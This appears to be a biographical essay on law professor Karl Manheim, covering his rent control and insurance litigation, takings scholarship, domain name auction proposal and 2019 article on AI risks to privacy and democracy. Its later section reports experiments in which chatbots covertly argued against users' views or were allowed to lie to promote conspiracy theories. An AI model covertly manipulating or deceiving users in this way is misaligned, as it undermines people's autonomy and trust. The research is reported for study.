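# Karl Manheim's career, from constitutional law to the law of artificial intelligence

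## How did a physics student become a constitutional law professor?

Karl Manheim is an emeritus professor at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles. He taught constitutional law there for more than thirty years, and since 2018 he has taught the law of artificial intelligence. People who follow debates about AI may know him from a 2019 article on the risks AI poses to privacy and democracy, or for opposing the view that the First Amendment protects the text, images, recommendations or decisions that AI systems produce. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars government from abridging freedom of speech. For most of his career, though, he worked on other parts of the Constitution, and much of that work concerned how far government may control the prices that private owners charge.

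Manheim's first degree was in physics, from Bradley University in Illinois, where he belonged to the class of 1971. In *Scientific Laws* (2020), an article in the university's magazine, he said his time in the physics department was the best in his life. Before enrolling, he had sailed in the merchant marine and worked for the presidential candidate Eugene McCarthy at the 1968 Democratic convention in Chicago, while police fought antiwar protesters outside. After studying physics, he applied to graduate schools and law schools at the same time, and by his own account he chose between them only when the schools wanted tuition deposits.

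He took a JD, the standard American law degree, at Northeastern University and an LLM, a master's degree in law, at Harvard. He was admitted to the California bar in 1974, according to *Karl Manheim* on ICANNWiki, a wiki on internet governance. He began teaching at Loyola in 1975, according to Loyola Law School's *Faculty*, a set of biographies, and left in 1980 for the Santa Monica City Attorney's Office. He returned to Loyola as a full-time faculty member in 1984. His faculty page, Loyola Law School's *Manheim, Karl M*, also lists teaching posts in Beijing (1992), at the University of Southern California (1996), in Bologna (2007 and 2010), at Aix-Marseille (2012 to 2015) and at UCLA (2017).

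### Rent control in Santa Monica

Santa Monica voters had adopted rent control by ballot initiative in April 1979, the year before Manheim arrived. A ballot initiative is a law or constitutional amendment that citizens propose by petition and voters adopt directly. According to the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Creighton v. City of Santa Monica* (1984), the measure's supporters told voters that the city council was hostile to any meaningful rent control, and the mayor endorsed the ballot statement against the measure. The measure created an elected board of five commissioners with power to set maximum rents and to decide whether an owner could take an apartment off the rental market.

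By the time of *Creighton*, the board had eight staff attorneys and had been a party to well over three hundred cases. Taxpayers in that suit argued that the board had no authority to write its own budget or hire its own lawyers, and the trial judge agreed. The appeals court reversed because it read the initiative as an attempt by voters to keep rent control out of the council's hands. The opinion lists Manheim as a deputy city attorney on the winning side.

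Manheim was again among the city's lawyers in a harder case that reached the California Supreme Court the same month, *Nash v. City of Santa Monica* (1984). The owner of an apartment building wanted to evict his tenants and tear the building down, but a city law required a permit that he did not have. The trial court had held that applying the law this way deprived him of property without due process. The Supreme Court upheld the permit rule, as the California Court of Appeal noted in *Javidzad v. City of Santa Monica* (1988), though three of the seven justices dissented at least in part.

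Manheim later wrote at least two articles on the same subject, beginning with *Tenant Eviction Protection and the Takings Clause* (1989). The second, from 2005, clearly overlaps with his old job, since it cites *Nash*. It also cites the California Supreme Court's *Kavanau v. Santa Monica Rent Control Bd* (1997), in which he helped represent the rent board while a professor. The city job may well be why he took up the subject, but Loyola's biographies do not give it as the reason, and the author's note to the 2005 article lists only his Loyola post.

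### What counts as a taking

The Constitution's Takings Clause requires government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The clause is fairly simple to apply when a city seizes a house to build a road, but harder to apply to regulation, which can cost owners a lot of money while leaving them in possession of their property. The US Supreme Court has held since 1922 that regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, and courts have disagreed ever since about where that limit is.

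Manheim (2005), in *Rent Control in the New Lochner Era*, divided the cases by what government does. Government must pay if it occupies property or if its rule eliminates all the property's value, however good its reasons. If it only regulates how the owner uses the property, courts consider the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action. Courts had traditionally deferred to the legislature in such cases.

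He complained that federal judges had stopped deferring in rent control cases. The title refers to *Lochner v. New York*, the 1905 Supreme Court decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours, and to the period that followed, when judges readily overturned economic laws. Manheim pointed out that rent control had survived even then. By his count, the Supreme Court had considered it at least a dozen times and upheld it all but once. The exception was a 1924 case in which the justices let a lower court ask whether the wartime emergency behind the law was over.

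He identified two new theories that landlords were using. One divides property into parts. Suppose an apartment would rent for $1,500 on the open market and the law caps the rent at $1,200. Under this theory, the missing $300 is a separate piece of property, so the law has taken all of it and the city must pay. Otherwise, the law has only cut the owner's rent by a fifth, which is ordinary regulation. The Supreme Court had firmly rejected this theory in 2002, so Manheim treated it as finished.

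Courts still used the other theory when he wrote. In two cases about building permits, the Supreme Court had required that a city's permit conditions "substantially advance" a legitimate public interest. The worry was that officials might use permits to extract things they had no right to. Manheim gave the example of a state that demands you give up your First Amendment rights in return for a building permit. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, then applied the same test to rent control, where nobody was asking for a permit.

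Manheim objected to this for three reasons. First, the Due Process Clause, which guards against arbitrary government, covers whether a law sensibly serves its purpose, while the Takings Clause deals with severe losses and payment for them. Second, the test required judges to rank public interests by importance. Third, it made them decide whether an economic policy would work, which he thought they were badly placed to do.

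His main example of the last problem was *Cashman v. Cotati* (2004), a case about mobile-home parks, where residents typically own their homes and rent the land. Low ground rent lets a departing resident sell the home at a premium, so the newcomer's housing is no cheaper. The Ninth Circuit thought this defeated the purpose of the rent control law. The trial court had found that no such premium existed, but the appeals court disregarded that finding and required the city to show that a premium could not arise. Manheim wrote that this standard "pretty much doomed mobilehome rent control".

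The economics in *Cashman* is not foolish, and a city council would do well to consider it. Manheim's stronger argument is about who should decide. He also argued that because moving is expensive and housing is scarce, each landlord has something like a small monopoly over sitting tenants. That seems to me too thin a basis for concluding that rent control helps tenants overall, but the constitutional argument does not depend on it.

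Soon after Manheim submitted the article, the Supreme Court held in *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005) that the "substantially advance" test has no place in most takings cases, the result he had argued for. Landlords have since tried a different argument. The Court widened the class of physical takings in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), and landlords who petitioned it in the 2023–24 term argued that limits on eviction belong in that class. Stanley-Becker (2024), in *Not a Physical Taking*, argues that they do not. The label matters because, on Manheim's account, government must pay for a physical taking whatever its reasons.

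### Proposition 103

Manheim continued to litigate after he joined the faculty. He was a volunteer attorney for the Southern California branch of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Loyola Law School says his cases covered fields including civil rights, environmental law, takings, municipal law and federalism. It also credits him with arguing in the California Supreme Court over Proposition 103, where he represented the measure's supporters.

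In November 1988, Californians passed Proposition 103, a ballot initiative that ordered insurers to cut prices for car and certain other insurance to at least 20 percent below their level of a year earlier. For the first year, an insurer could raise its reduced rates only if it was "substantially threatened with insolvency". After that, insurers would need the state insurance commissioner's approval before changing a rate.

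Insurers challenged the measure at once. Manheim was one of the lawyers for its supporters in the California Supreme Court's *Calfarm Ins. Co. v. Deukmejian* (1989), and they won most of what they wanted. The court unanimously upheld the price cut but struck out the insolvency condition. The court reasoned that a large insurer with profitable business in other states could lose money on every California policy without nearing insolvency, so the condition would deny it a fair return. The supporters argued that courts often allow temporary price freezes, but the justices answered that a freeze normally keeps prices where sellers had set them, whereas this law began by cutting them by a fifth.

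The court took its test from rent control: whether the final price gives the seller a fair return. It quoted the rule from *Fisher v. City of Berkeley*, a 1984 case in which the California Supreme Court largely upheld Berkeley's rent ordinance. Manheim had worked on that case too, as a lawyer for Santa Monica, which supported Berkeley as a friend of the court.

The dispute then turned to how the commissioner, John Garamendi, calculated the refunds that insurers owed. In the California Supreme Court's *20th Century Ins. Co. v. Garamendi* (1994), Manheim represented Voter Revolt, which had drafted and campaigned for Proposition 103. A trial judge had thrown out much of Garamendi's method and held that the refund order against one insurer, 20th Century, was confiscatory, meaning so harsh that it took the company's property without fair payment.

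20th Century would still have made a profit of about $27 million in 1989 after refunding about $78 million, a return of roughly 11 percent on its capital of $243 million. The company argued that it would lose about $2 million, because its after-tax revenue that year was only about $76 million. But the court noted that lower premiums would also have cut its taxes and commissions by about $29 million. The order left 20th Century's permitted rate only 1.11 percent below its 1987 rate, because the commissioner had already adjusted the 20 percent cut to avoid confiscation.

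The seven justices ruled unanimously for Garamendi and Voter Revolt. They held that a regulated company has an interest in making a profit but no constitutional right to one. It must ordinarily show "deep financial hardship" before a court will call a rate confiscatory. The justices declined to reconsider that autumn, which left 20th Century owing $119 million in rebates, as the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported.

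Loyola does not say which Proposition 103 case Manheim argued, and the published opinions list the lawyers without identifying who argued. It was probably the 1994 case, since his name comes first among Voter Revolt's counsel.

### Voters as lawmakers, and a mandate to buy

Manheim later wrote *A Structural Theory of the Initiative Power in California* (1998) with Edward P. Howard, one of his co-counsel in 1994. California's initiative power is unusually strong because the legislature cannot amend a law that voters passed by initiative unless the voters approve or the initiative itself permits it. Proposition 103 permitted only amendments that "further its purposes". Legislators voted unanimously in 1990 to exempt surety insurance from the proposition, but the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption in *Amwest Surety Ins. Co. v. Wilson* (1995). Howard, but not Manheim, was among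 Voter Revolt's lawyers in that case.

A single vote in 1988 had bound every later legislature, and it is not obvious where such a power fits in a government of three branches. The problem has persisted since the article appeared. Carrillo (2017), in *California Constitutional Law*, argues that courts still have only one tool for resolving conflicts between the electorate and the other branches, which is to ask whether a measure amends the state constitution or revises it. Voters may amend the constitution by initiative but may not revise it that way.

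Manheim defended rent control and insurance regulation, but he does not seem to read the Takings Clause narrowly for every regulation. In *The Health Insurance Mandate*, Manheim (2015) considered the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which required most Americans to have health insurance or pay a penalty. The Supreme Court had upheld the penalty in 2012 as a tax, and the government owes nobody compensation for collecting taxes. Some lower courts, however, had held that the penalty was not a tax for the purposes of the clause that requires revenue bills to start in the House of Representatives, because Congress had not designed it to raise revenue. Manheim suggested that the same reasoning might apply to the Takings Clause, and that the penalty might then lose its exemption.

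He meant the analysis to cover any law that orders people to buy something. He considered the takings question much harder than it first appears and thought it would inevitably come up as the Act took effect. Congress has since removed much of the reason to raise it by reducing the penalty to zero from 2019.

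## What brought technology into his legal work?

Manheim qualified in technology law long before he published on it. ICANNWiki dates his admission to the US patent bar to 1980, the year he left Loyola for Santa Monica, though Loyola's biographies don't mention it. His physics degree would have helped, because the US Patent and Trademark Office requires members of the patent bar, who may represent inventors before it, to have scientific or technical training. The wiki lists no patent cases for him, but it names him as co-founder and board chairman of a company called Prosetta Antiviral.

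The earliest technology article among the selected publications on his Loyola Law School faculty page is from February 2002. It appeared in *The Intellectual Property Strategist* and covered the legal, practical and ethical implications of patenting human genomes. The patent office was then granting patents on isolated human genes, which the Supreme Court ended in 2013 for naturally occurring DNA. The faculty page gives only the article's title, which does not indicate whether he supported such patents.

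Around the same time, he co-directed the Program for Law & Technology, which Loyola ran jointly with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Loyola's biographies don't describe the program's work. Manheim wrote introductions to two law review symposia, in 2002 and 2005, both called "At the Crossroads of Law & Technology". The program may have organized them, but the faculty page doesn't connect them to it.

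His main work on technology from these years concerns internet addresses. In *An Economic Analysis of Domain Name Policy* (2004), Manheim and Lawrence Solum, then a law professor at the University of San Diego, asked who should decide which new endings, such as .com or .museum, an internet address may have. They proposed selling the new endings at auction.

### How internet names work

Every computer on the internet needs a numerical address, roughly like a phone number. A domain name such as www.amazon.com stands in for the number because people remember words more easily. The last part of the name, .com, is the top-level domain, and amazon is a second-level domain within it.

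Suppose Ben wants to visit www.alice.com. In the simplest case, his network queries one of the internet's root servers for the location of the .com directory. The root servers hold the master list of top-level domains, and there were 13 of them when Manheim and Solum wrote. The .com directory then supplies the address of alice.com, and the computer there supplies the address of www.alice.com. Local networks keep copies of earlier answers, so most searches never reach the root servers.

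The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private nonprofit corporation founded in 1998, decides which top-level domains go on the master list. It took on the job under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce. Separate organizations, called registries, run the individual domains. Verisign, for example, ran .com. At the time there were 14 generic top-level domains, plus the two-letter ones for countries and territories, such as .fr for France.

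Seven of the 14 came from a single round of applications in 2000. Each of the 44 applicants paid ICANN a nonrefundable $50,000 and got three minutes to address its board. The board members discussed, among other things, whether people could pronounce the proposed names. They chose .aero over .air because they felt air was a public resource. Manheim and Solum called this "no way to make law, sausage or domain name policy". Three years later ICANN was still reviewing the results and had approved no more.

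### What is scarce about a name

Manheim and Solum called domain names scarce in the economist's sense, in which anything costly is scarce, however much of it exists. They acknowledged that an engineer would see no shortage. Even with a limit of ten characters, there are nearly five quadrillion possible top-level domains.

The root servers cost money to run, and the authors assumed that the system could then handle between 1,000 and 10,000 top-level domains. They took that range from a conversation with an ICANN adviser and considered it conservative. Their more important point was that good names are rare. They doubted that anyone would expect equal bids if the top-level domains .sex and .8ki3_d were auctioned. Second-level names already had a resale market, where business.com sold for $150,000 in 1997 and $7.5 million in 1999. The authors compared names to land, which is plentiful in the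 Gobi Desert but still expensive at the best sites.

They also thought that policymakers were making the shortage worse by assuming that no top-level domain should ever close. If a nonprofit opened .parks for public parks and only 95 parks signed up, a guarantee of permanent service from ICANN would let those 95 addresses occupy one of the limited places on the list forever. Manheim and Solum would have let the market decide whether .parks survived. A new owner could close it, perhaps after a year's notice, and use its place for a different name. This would be hard on the parks, and Manheim and Solum accepted that ICANN might prefer to protect them. In that case, they wrote, ICANN should release new places gradually, because nobody could know in 2004 which names people would want in 2010.

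Manheim and Solum next asked whether a market could distribute the names at all. Markets are bad at supplying public goods, such as national defense, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which a seller cannot withhold from people who don't pay. Looking up a web address nearly meets both conditions, but running a top-level domain meets neither, since only one registry can run .com and ICANN can leave any registry off the list. They concluded that places on the list were private goods, which markets generally distribute well.

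But they did not want competing lists. With several in use, www.amazon.com might take one person to the retailer and another to a tour operator in Brazil. They expected a single provider to win in any case, because people benefit from using the same list as everyone else and most of the cost of running one is fixed. ICANN therefore held a natural monopoly, and they argued that it should run the list for the public's benefit rather than to maximize its profit.

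### Fifty places for sale

Manheim and Solum took their model from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephones in the United States. The FCC used to award broadcast licenses by comparing applicants at hearings, and later switched to auctions. It still gave phone companies their numbers for free, which encouraged them to waste numbers.

Under the proposal, ICANN would auction 50 new top-level domains, close to the 44 applications of 2000. The minimum bid would be about $50,000, and winners would hold their domains for a renewable term. Bidders would have to show that they had the money and technical ability to run a domain. They would also propose the names, so the auction would determine both which domains were created and who ran them.

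The article gives a made-up example with 100 bidders and about a day and a half left. A Hollywood company leads with $250,000 for .movie. Afilias is in 50th place with $195,000 for .site, and Nokia is 51st with $194,500 for .mobile. If bidding stopped there, Afilias would get its domain and Nokia would miss out by $500. The order within the top 50 makes no difference, so the real competition is between bidders near the cutoff, and both companies have reason to raise their bids before time runs out.

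This design cleverly makes bidders for different names compete for the same 50 places. In an ordinary auction, IBM could win .ibm with the minimum bid, because it owns the trademark and no one else could bid. Here it would have to compete with bidders for names like .movie and .mobile. This also makes collusion risky. If Playboy and Hustler agreed to keep their bids for .sex low, both could lose to higher bids for other names.

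The .museum domain would probably never have won such an auction, even though it might do more good than some names that would. Manheim and Solum answered this objection by saying that ICANN could use the proceeds to subsidize domains with social value but little commercial value. ICANN needed money because its annual budget was about $4 million and many country registries refused to pay their share. But someone would still have to decide which domains deserved a subsidy, which would bring back some of the discretion that the auction was supposed to remove.

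A high bid may also be a poor measure of a domain's value to the public. Companies often buy their own names in a new domain just to keep others from using them. A registry could bid high because it expected to sell many such names, which would bring little benefit to the buyers or anyone else. The authors acknowledged that these purchases might increase, and correctly pointed out that they happened under the existing system too. But this doesn't show that an auction would pick the most useful domains.

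As they finished the article, Manheim and Solum learned that Milton Mueller and Lee McKnight had proposed a similar plan to add 40 domains a year by auction, with every winner paying the lowest winning bid. CircleID's *An Economic Analysis of Domain Name Policy*, a three-part web series based on Manheim and Solum's article, brought the idea to readers outside the law reviews.

In March 2003, ICANN instead published draft criteria for a few new "sponsored" domains, each restricted to a particular group, and gave the public one day to respond. Manheim and Solum sent in a critique. That December, ICANN invited applications for sponsored domains only.

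Manheim and Solum attributed the delay in adding new domains to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the businesses it oversees. Existing registries and trademark owners stood to lose from new domains, and both had a formal role in choosing ICANN's board. Ordinary users had too little at stake to attend meetings in Tunisia or Brazil. The explanation is plausible, though ICANN had described the 2000 round as an experiment, and caution could have produced the same delay. Manheim and Solum exempted existing domains from their proposed auction, partly because ICANN was less likely to approve a plan that threatened the incumbents. ICANNWiki lists Manheim as a member of ICANN's Noncommercial Users Constituency, which had opposed a business proposal to allow only restricted new domains.

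Manheim worried about monopoly both when he defended rent control and compulsory cuts in insurance prices and when he argued for auctions, though those positions may seem at odds. He thought landlords had a small monopoly over sitting tenants, and the domain name article accuses existing registries of charging monopoly prices. The article also borrows from takings law to explain why ICANN should add domains at a measured pace. It argues that ICANN should not unnecessarily wipe out existing owners' "reasonable investment-backed expectations," nearly the same phrase courts use when they decide whether a regulation has gone too far.

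### Congress and an online course

In 2007 Manheim was special counsel to the US House Judiciary subcommittee on courts, the internet and intellectual property. Loyola Law School lists the post but doesn't say which bills or hearings he worked on.

The subcommittee spent part of that year on patents and copyright. It held a hearing in February on the case for patent reform, and in April it heard from 3M, Dell, Amgen and others on a reform bill, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 1908* (2007). The head of the US Copyright Office testified in March, according to the committee's *Reforming Section 115 of the Copyright Act for the Digital Age* (2007), and in December the subcommittee considered a bill on enforcing intellectual property rights. The committee's notices for these hearings list witnesses but no staff, so they don't show whether Manheim had a part in any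 of them.

He also taught a course called Technology & Privacy with his Loyola colleague John Nockleby. Loyola Marymount University (LMU), which includes the law school, describes it as the school's "first-ever online course". Harvard's Berkman Center had already published Nockleby's online courses on privacy in 2002 and 2003, and thousands of people around the world took them.

The Loyola course combined recorded lectures with a live class, according to Loyola Law School's *Technology & Privacy*. Students also submitted questions, and the quality of those questions counted toward their participation grade. Participation made up 20 percent of the final grade, quizzes 30 percent, and a term paper of at least 20 pages the remaining 50 percent.

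Privacy is the clearest link between this period and Manheim's later writing on AI, since his 2019 AI article has the word in its title. The domain name article is a weaker link, because it is about who gets to own and sell names. It mentions the public database of registrants' contact details only to explain how registration works. It quotes a description of the database as "an important resource" for businesses, police and others, and does not discuss whether the people who register domains might want their details kept private.

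## How did he come to teach and write about AI?

In April 2018 Manheim gave a lecture at Kansai University in Osaka, Japan. The lecture inspired his best-known work on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: Risks to Privacy and Democracy*, which he wrote with Lyric Kaplan, a Loyola graduate who practiced privacy law in Los Angeles. Manheim and Kaplan dated their draft October 25, 2018. They were still making final edits the next April, when the US Justice Department released the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 election, and they added references to it. The *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* published the article in 2019.

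Manheim also began teaching AI law in 2018, as did his Loyola colleague Jeffery Atik, according to the author notes to their 2023 CalMatters commentary, *How a Supreme Court immigration case could help California regulate social media*. Loyola Law School lists Artificial Intelligence & Law among the courses Manheim has taught, but doesn't describe it. He already taught Technology & Privacy, a related subject.

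Law professors had argued since the 1990s about whether a new technology deserves its own course. Judge Frank Easterbrook thought law schools no more needed a course on internet law than one on "the law of the horse". Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, disagreed, and Manheim and Kaplan took his side. They called for a "law of the AI horse", meaning laws written specifically for AI.

Most law schools had no such course at the time. For *Teaching Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Johnson and Shen searched the online catalogs of 197 American law schools for courses offered since spring 2016 that spent at least a third of their time on law and AI. Through the 2019–20 school year, 26 percent of the schools had offered at least one such course and 13 percent more than one. The true numbers were probably higher, since some catalogs were out of date or behind a password. Manheim and Atik still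 started fairly early, though Edwina Rissland, who researched how to model legal reasoning in a computer, had taught a course on AI and law at Harvard from 1985 to 1996.

### From personal data to hidden influence

Manheim and Kaplan wrote that AI surely put democratic institutions and values at risk, though humans "may not be at risk as a species." They mentioned the scientists and philosophers who consider AI a threat to humanity's existence, but said that they did "not go nearly that far." They also ranked climate change as a graver problem than AI.

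Their argument starts with the demand for data. Machine learning systems find patterns in examples and usually do better with more and better examples, so a company has reason to collect more data than it needs and find new uses for it later. Phones, web browsers and household devices supply a great deal of it. One database may reveal little about a person, but software can merge many into a detailed profile.

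Removing people's names doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at the University of Melbourne identified some Australian patients from supposedly anonymous medical bills. Someone else used New York taxi records to find out where celebrities were picked up and how much they tipped.

Manheim and Kaplan distinguished two kinds of privacy that this threatens. Informational privacy is control over who collects and uses facts about you. Decisional privacy, or autonomy, is the freedom to make personal choices without interference or covert manipulation. Informational privacy protects decisional privacy, because someone who knows your habits, friends and health problems may be able to steer what you do.

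Targeted advertising was their main example. They accepted that it saves shoppers time and pays for free services, but they thought an advertiser with a detailed enough profile could create a desire that you would mistake for your own choice. They described a scale from persuasion through manipulation to coercion, and noted that philosophers disagree about the boundaries. They didn't draw the boundaries themselves, so it's hard to say how much advertising they would have counted as manipulation.

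American law offered little protection. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches generally don't apply when the government gets your information from a company you gave it to. The Supreme Court had narrowed this rule in *Carpenter v. United States* in June 2018, holding that police generally need a warrant for records of where a phone has been. Federal privacy statutes covered only certain fields, such as health and finance. In other fields, people depended largely on state law and companies' privacy policies. Manheim and Kaplan cited an estimate that reading all the policies a person typically encounters would take 76 eight-hour days.

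### Voters as targets

Political campaigns can use the same methods as advertisers. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used data that researchers had harvested from 87 million Facebook users without the users' consent, partly through a personality quiz. It combined the quiz results with up to 5,000 other pieces of information about each person and used the profiles to promote Donald Trump and two other Republicans. Manheim and Kaplan reported that the firm targeted voters with as many as 50,000 versions of an ad per day. They worried about covert campaigns, which hide who is speaking and who is paying, because election law relies on the public knowing both.

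Their evidence that this changed votes was weak. They quoted the firm's chief executive boasting that he had put Trump in the White House, but a footnote cited an article in *The Atlantic* whose title said that even Cambridge Analytica didn't believe its own hype. A Facebook experiment from 2010 is better evidence of a platform's power. Facebook showed some users which of their friends had voted that day, and turnout among those users rose. A platform could help one party by choosing whom to remind to vote, but that is different from changing people's minds.

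Manheim and Kaplan also blamed recommendation algorithms, which choose what to show each user, usually to keep that user on the platform. They wrote that YouTube's algorithm promoted conspiracy theories and that social media companies had little incentive to police false stories that made them money. They concluded that "the advantage goes to fake news". They listed the First Amendment among the things that helped fake news publishers, and Manheim would later argue that it does not cover AI output.

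They wrote this more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The most advanced program for faking written text at the time came from OpenAI. It produced unusually fluent text, and OpenAI had declined to release it in full because it feared misuse.

### Decisions without reasons

The next part of the argument concerns AI that makes or guides official decisions. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence because the court had considered a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS had rated him high risk, and he could not examine how it calculated the score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his challenge in 2016, partly because the judge had been free to disregard the score.

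Manheim and Kaplan treated such programs as black boxes, but a program can be opaque for two reasons. A large neural network may be too complicated for anyone to explain, while COMPAS was opaque mainly because its maker kept the method a trade secret. A disclosure law could end the secrecy but would do much less to make a complicated network understandable.

They also cited an investigation by the news organization ProPublica that found COMPAS wrongly labeled black defendants in Florida as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. They took this as proof of discrimination. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk of reoffending for both groups. Researchers then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses. A law against biased algorithms therefore has to specify which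 kind of fairness it requires, though this result doesn't excuse COMPAS.

Manheim's background in constitutional law is most visible in the article's discussion of equal protection and state action. Courts generally find a violation of the Equal Protection Clause only if someone intended to discriminate, and software has no intentions. Under the state action doctrine, the Constitution also mostly binds government and not private companies. One of the article's examples is ICANN, a private corporation with no constitutional duty to respect due process or free speech. Manheim had criticized its handling of domain names years earlier.

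### What the article asked for

In 2019 the United States left most of this to the industry. If an advertising company broke the rules of the Digital Advertising Alliance, the main trade coalition, the worst it faced was losing its membership. Protecting users could cost far more than that. Facebook's shares fell by about 20 percent in one day in July 2018, a loss of more than $100 billion, and many analysts attributed the fall to new European privacy rules. Those rules allowed fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. Manheim and Kaplan thought that only law could change companies' incentives, and they gave Congress a long list of proposals. On privacy, they suggested that it:

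- treat informational privacy as a fundamental human right
- require companies to design privacy into their products, and give them incentives to care about it
- make companies get consent before they use people's data, instead of leaving people to opt out
- require full disclosure of how companies later use the data
- impose liability for collecting, using or trading data without consent
- recognize that people own and control the data about them
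- set specific standards for privacy, cybersecurity and anonymity, with penalties and a right for individuals to sue
- subject connected devices, and the merging and analysis of data, to regulation and outside audits
- promote blockchain or similar ownership records, so that people can sell the use of their data
- require human supervision of algorithms that use personal information, and a clear justification for automated decisions

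To protect democracy, they wanted AI regulation that would:

- make developers accountable for how they design AI and how it works, and open its training and operating data to inspection
- ensure that independent testers can reproduce an AI system's results
- override the third-party doctrine, the state action doctrine and the intent requirement when people challenge AI systems or privacy violations on constitutional grounds
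- enforce ethical principles for those who design, build and deploy AI
- promote openness in AI development, systems and databases
- keep decisions about fundamental rights out of the hands of autonomous systems
- limit the legal immunity of large platforms that fail to take feasible steps against disinformation
- limit the market power of AI companies, if necessary by breaking them up
- add two rules to the three laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction: human well-being and values come first, and autonomous systems must disclose what they are and explain themselves

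The authors called the privacy proposals a "wish list" and did not expect Congress to adopt their recommendations soon. Some would be difficult to carry out. As the authors acknowledged, Congress can't just make the Constitution bind private companies. It could, however, create similar rights by statute, as it did in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The privacy proposals also rely heavily on consent, even though the article describes people happily downloading apps without reading the terms. Asking first is better than not asking, but many people would probably click "yes". It is also odd to encourage people to sell their privacy if it is a fundamental right.

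Congress still has not passed a general privacy law or a comprehensive law on AI. California's Consumer Privacy Act, which Manheim and Kaplan praised as the broadest in the country, took effect in 2020, and the state's voters strengthened it that year by ballot initiative. The act mostly lets people opt out of the sale of their data, whereas Manheim and Kaplan wanted companies to ask first.

The European Union has come closer. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024 and taking effect in stages, bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques in ways that cause significant harm. It also requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and humans to oversee high-risk systems, including some that courts use. Another EU law requires online political advertisers to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them. Neither law gives people ownership of their data.

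### Does AI manipulate voters?

Researchers have since tested much of what Manheim and Kaplan feared, mostly with chatbots. The results cast doubt on the idea that a detailed profile of someone makes them much easier to persuade. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive AI changed people's attitudes, but that tailoring its messages to the individual worked little better than sending everyone the same message.

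Covert influence did even worse in a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21.

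That is strong evidence against the idea that AI systems quietly rewrite people's political views. It doesn't settle the matter for recommendation algorithms, because the chatbot had to wait for the user to raise the subject, whereas a platform can show people political content all day. It also doesn't affect the complaint about informational privacy, which is that companies take people's data without asking, whether or not their ads work.

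Open persuasion by AI, however, is now very effective. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems compete with elite debaters, including world champions, over British policy questions. The AI moved people 4.6 points further and wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length and speed, it only tied with debaters they had specially coached. Its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly, which requires no secret profile. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) also found that AI beat standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people.

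This may not be the danger the article described. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A chatbot that wins an argument with accurate facts does not obviously violate anyone's autonomy.

But the facts may be false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) allowed AI models to lie and asked them to argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. Neither the truth nor fake news had a consistent advantage, although Manheim and Kaplan had concluded that fake news does. Arguing against a conspiracy theory produced large changes of mind more often than arguing for one, and later corrections undid the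 effect of the lies. Instructing a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies.

This research strengthens the case for their proposal that AI systems disclose themselves, provided that the disclosure covers any intent to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues. The researchers estimate that telling people a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue. A label alone made little difference, so a rule that a chatbot must identify itself as a chatbot, such as the one California adopted in 2018, may achieve little.

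It is also unclear how much AI persuasion happens outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli found no real-world evidence of it as of November. Campaigns may just be slow to adopt it. CBS News reported in October that American campaigns were experimenting with AI text messages, mainly to hear from more voters and only sometimes to persuade them (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026). Voters can also ignore a text message, and the large effects come from people who stay for a conversation.

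### Retirement and a planned book

Manheim turned to AI near the end of his full-time career. The 2019 article lists him as a professor of law at Loyola. By May 2020, Bradley University described him as retired and said he had returned in recent years to his science background to teach technical law. According to the 2023 note in CalMatters, he was an emeritus professor (a retired professor who keeps the title and often some ties to the school) and had taught AI law since 2018.

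Loyola Law School still lists him as "Professor in Residence" on its faculty page. The newest publication there is from 2019, so the page may be out of date, or he may have kept a teaching post after he retired. He probably left his full-time position by early 2020 and kept teaching AI law for some time afterward.

It is less certain that he still teaches it. Post's feature on AI teaching at Loyola, *Training Lawyers for an AI World*, includes students who graduate between 2026 and 2028. It names three other professors but mentions neither Manheim nor Atik. One of the three, Andrew Keane Woods, has students analyze the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. Manheim and Kaplan had cited an article by Woods on how such terms can displace ordinary law.

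According to the Bradley University profile, Manheim was also working on a book combining physics and constitutional law. He does not appear to have published it.

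## Why does he argue that AI output is not protected speech?

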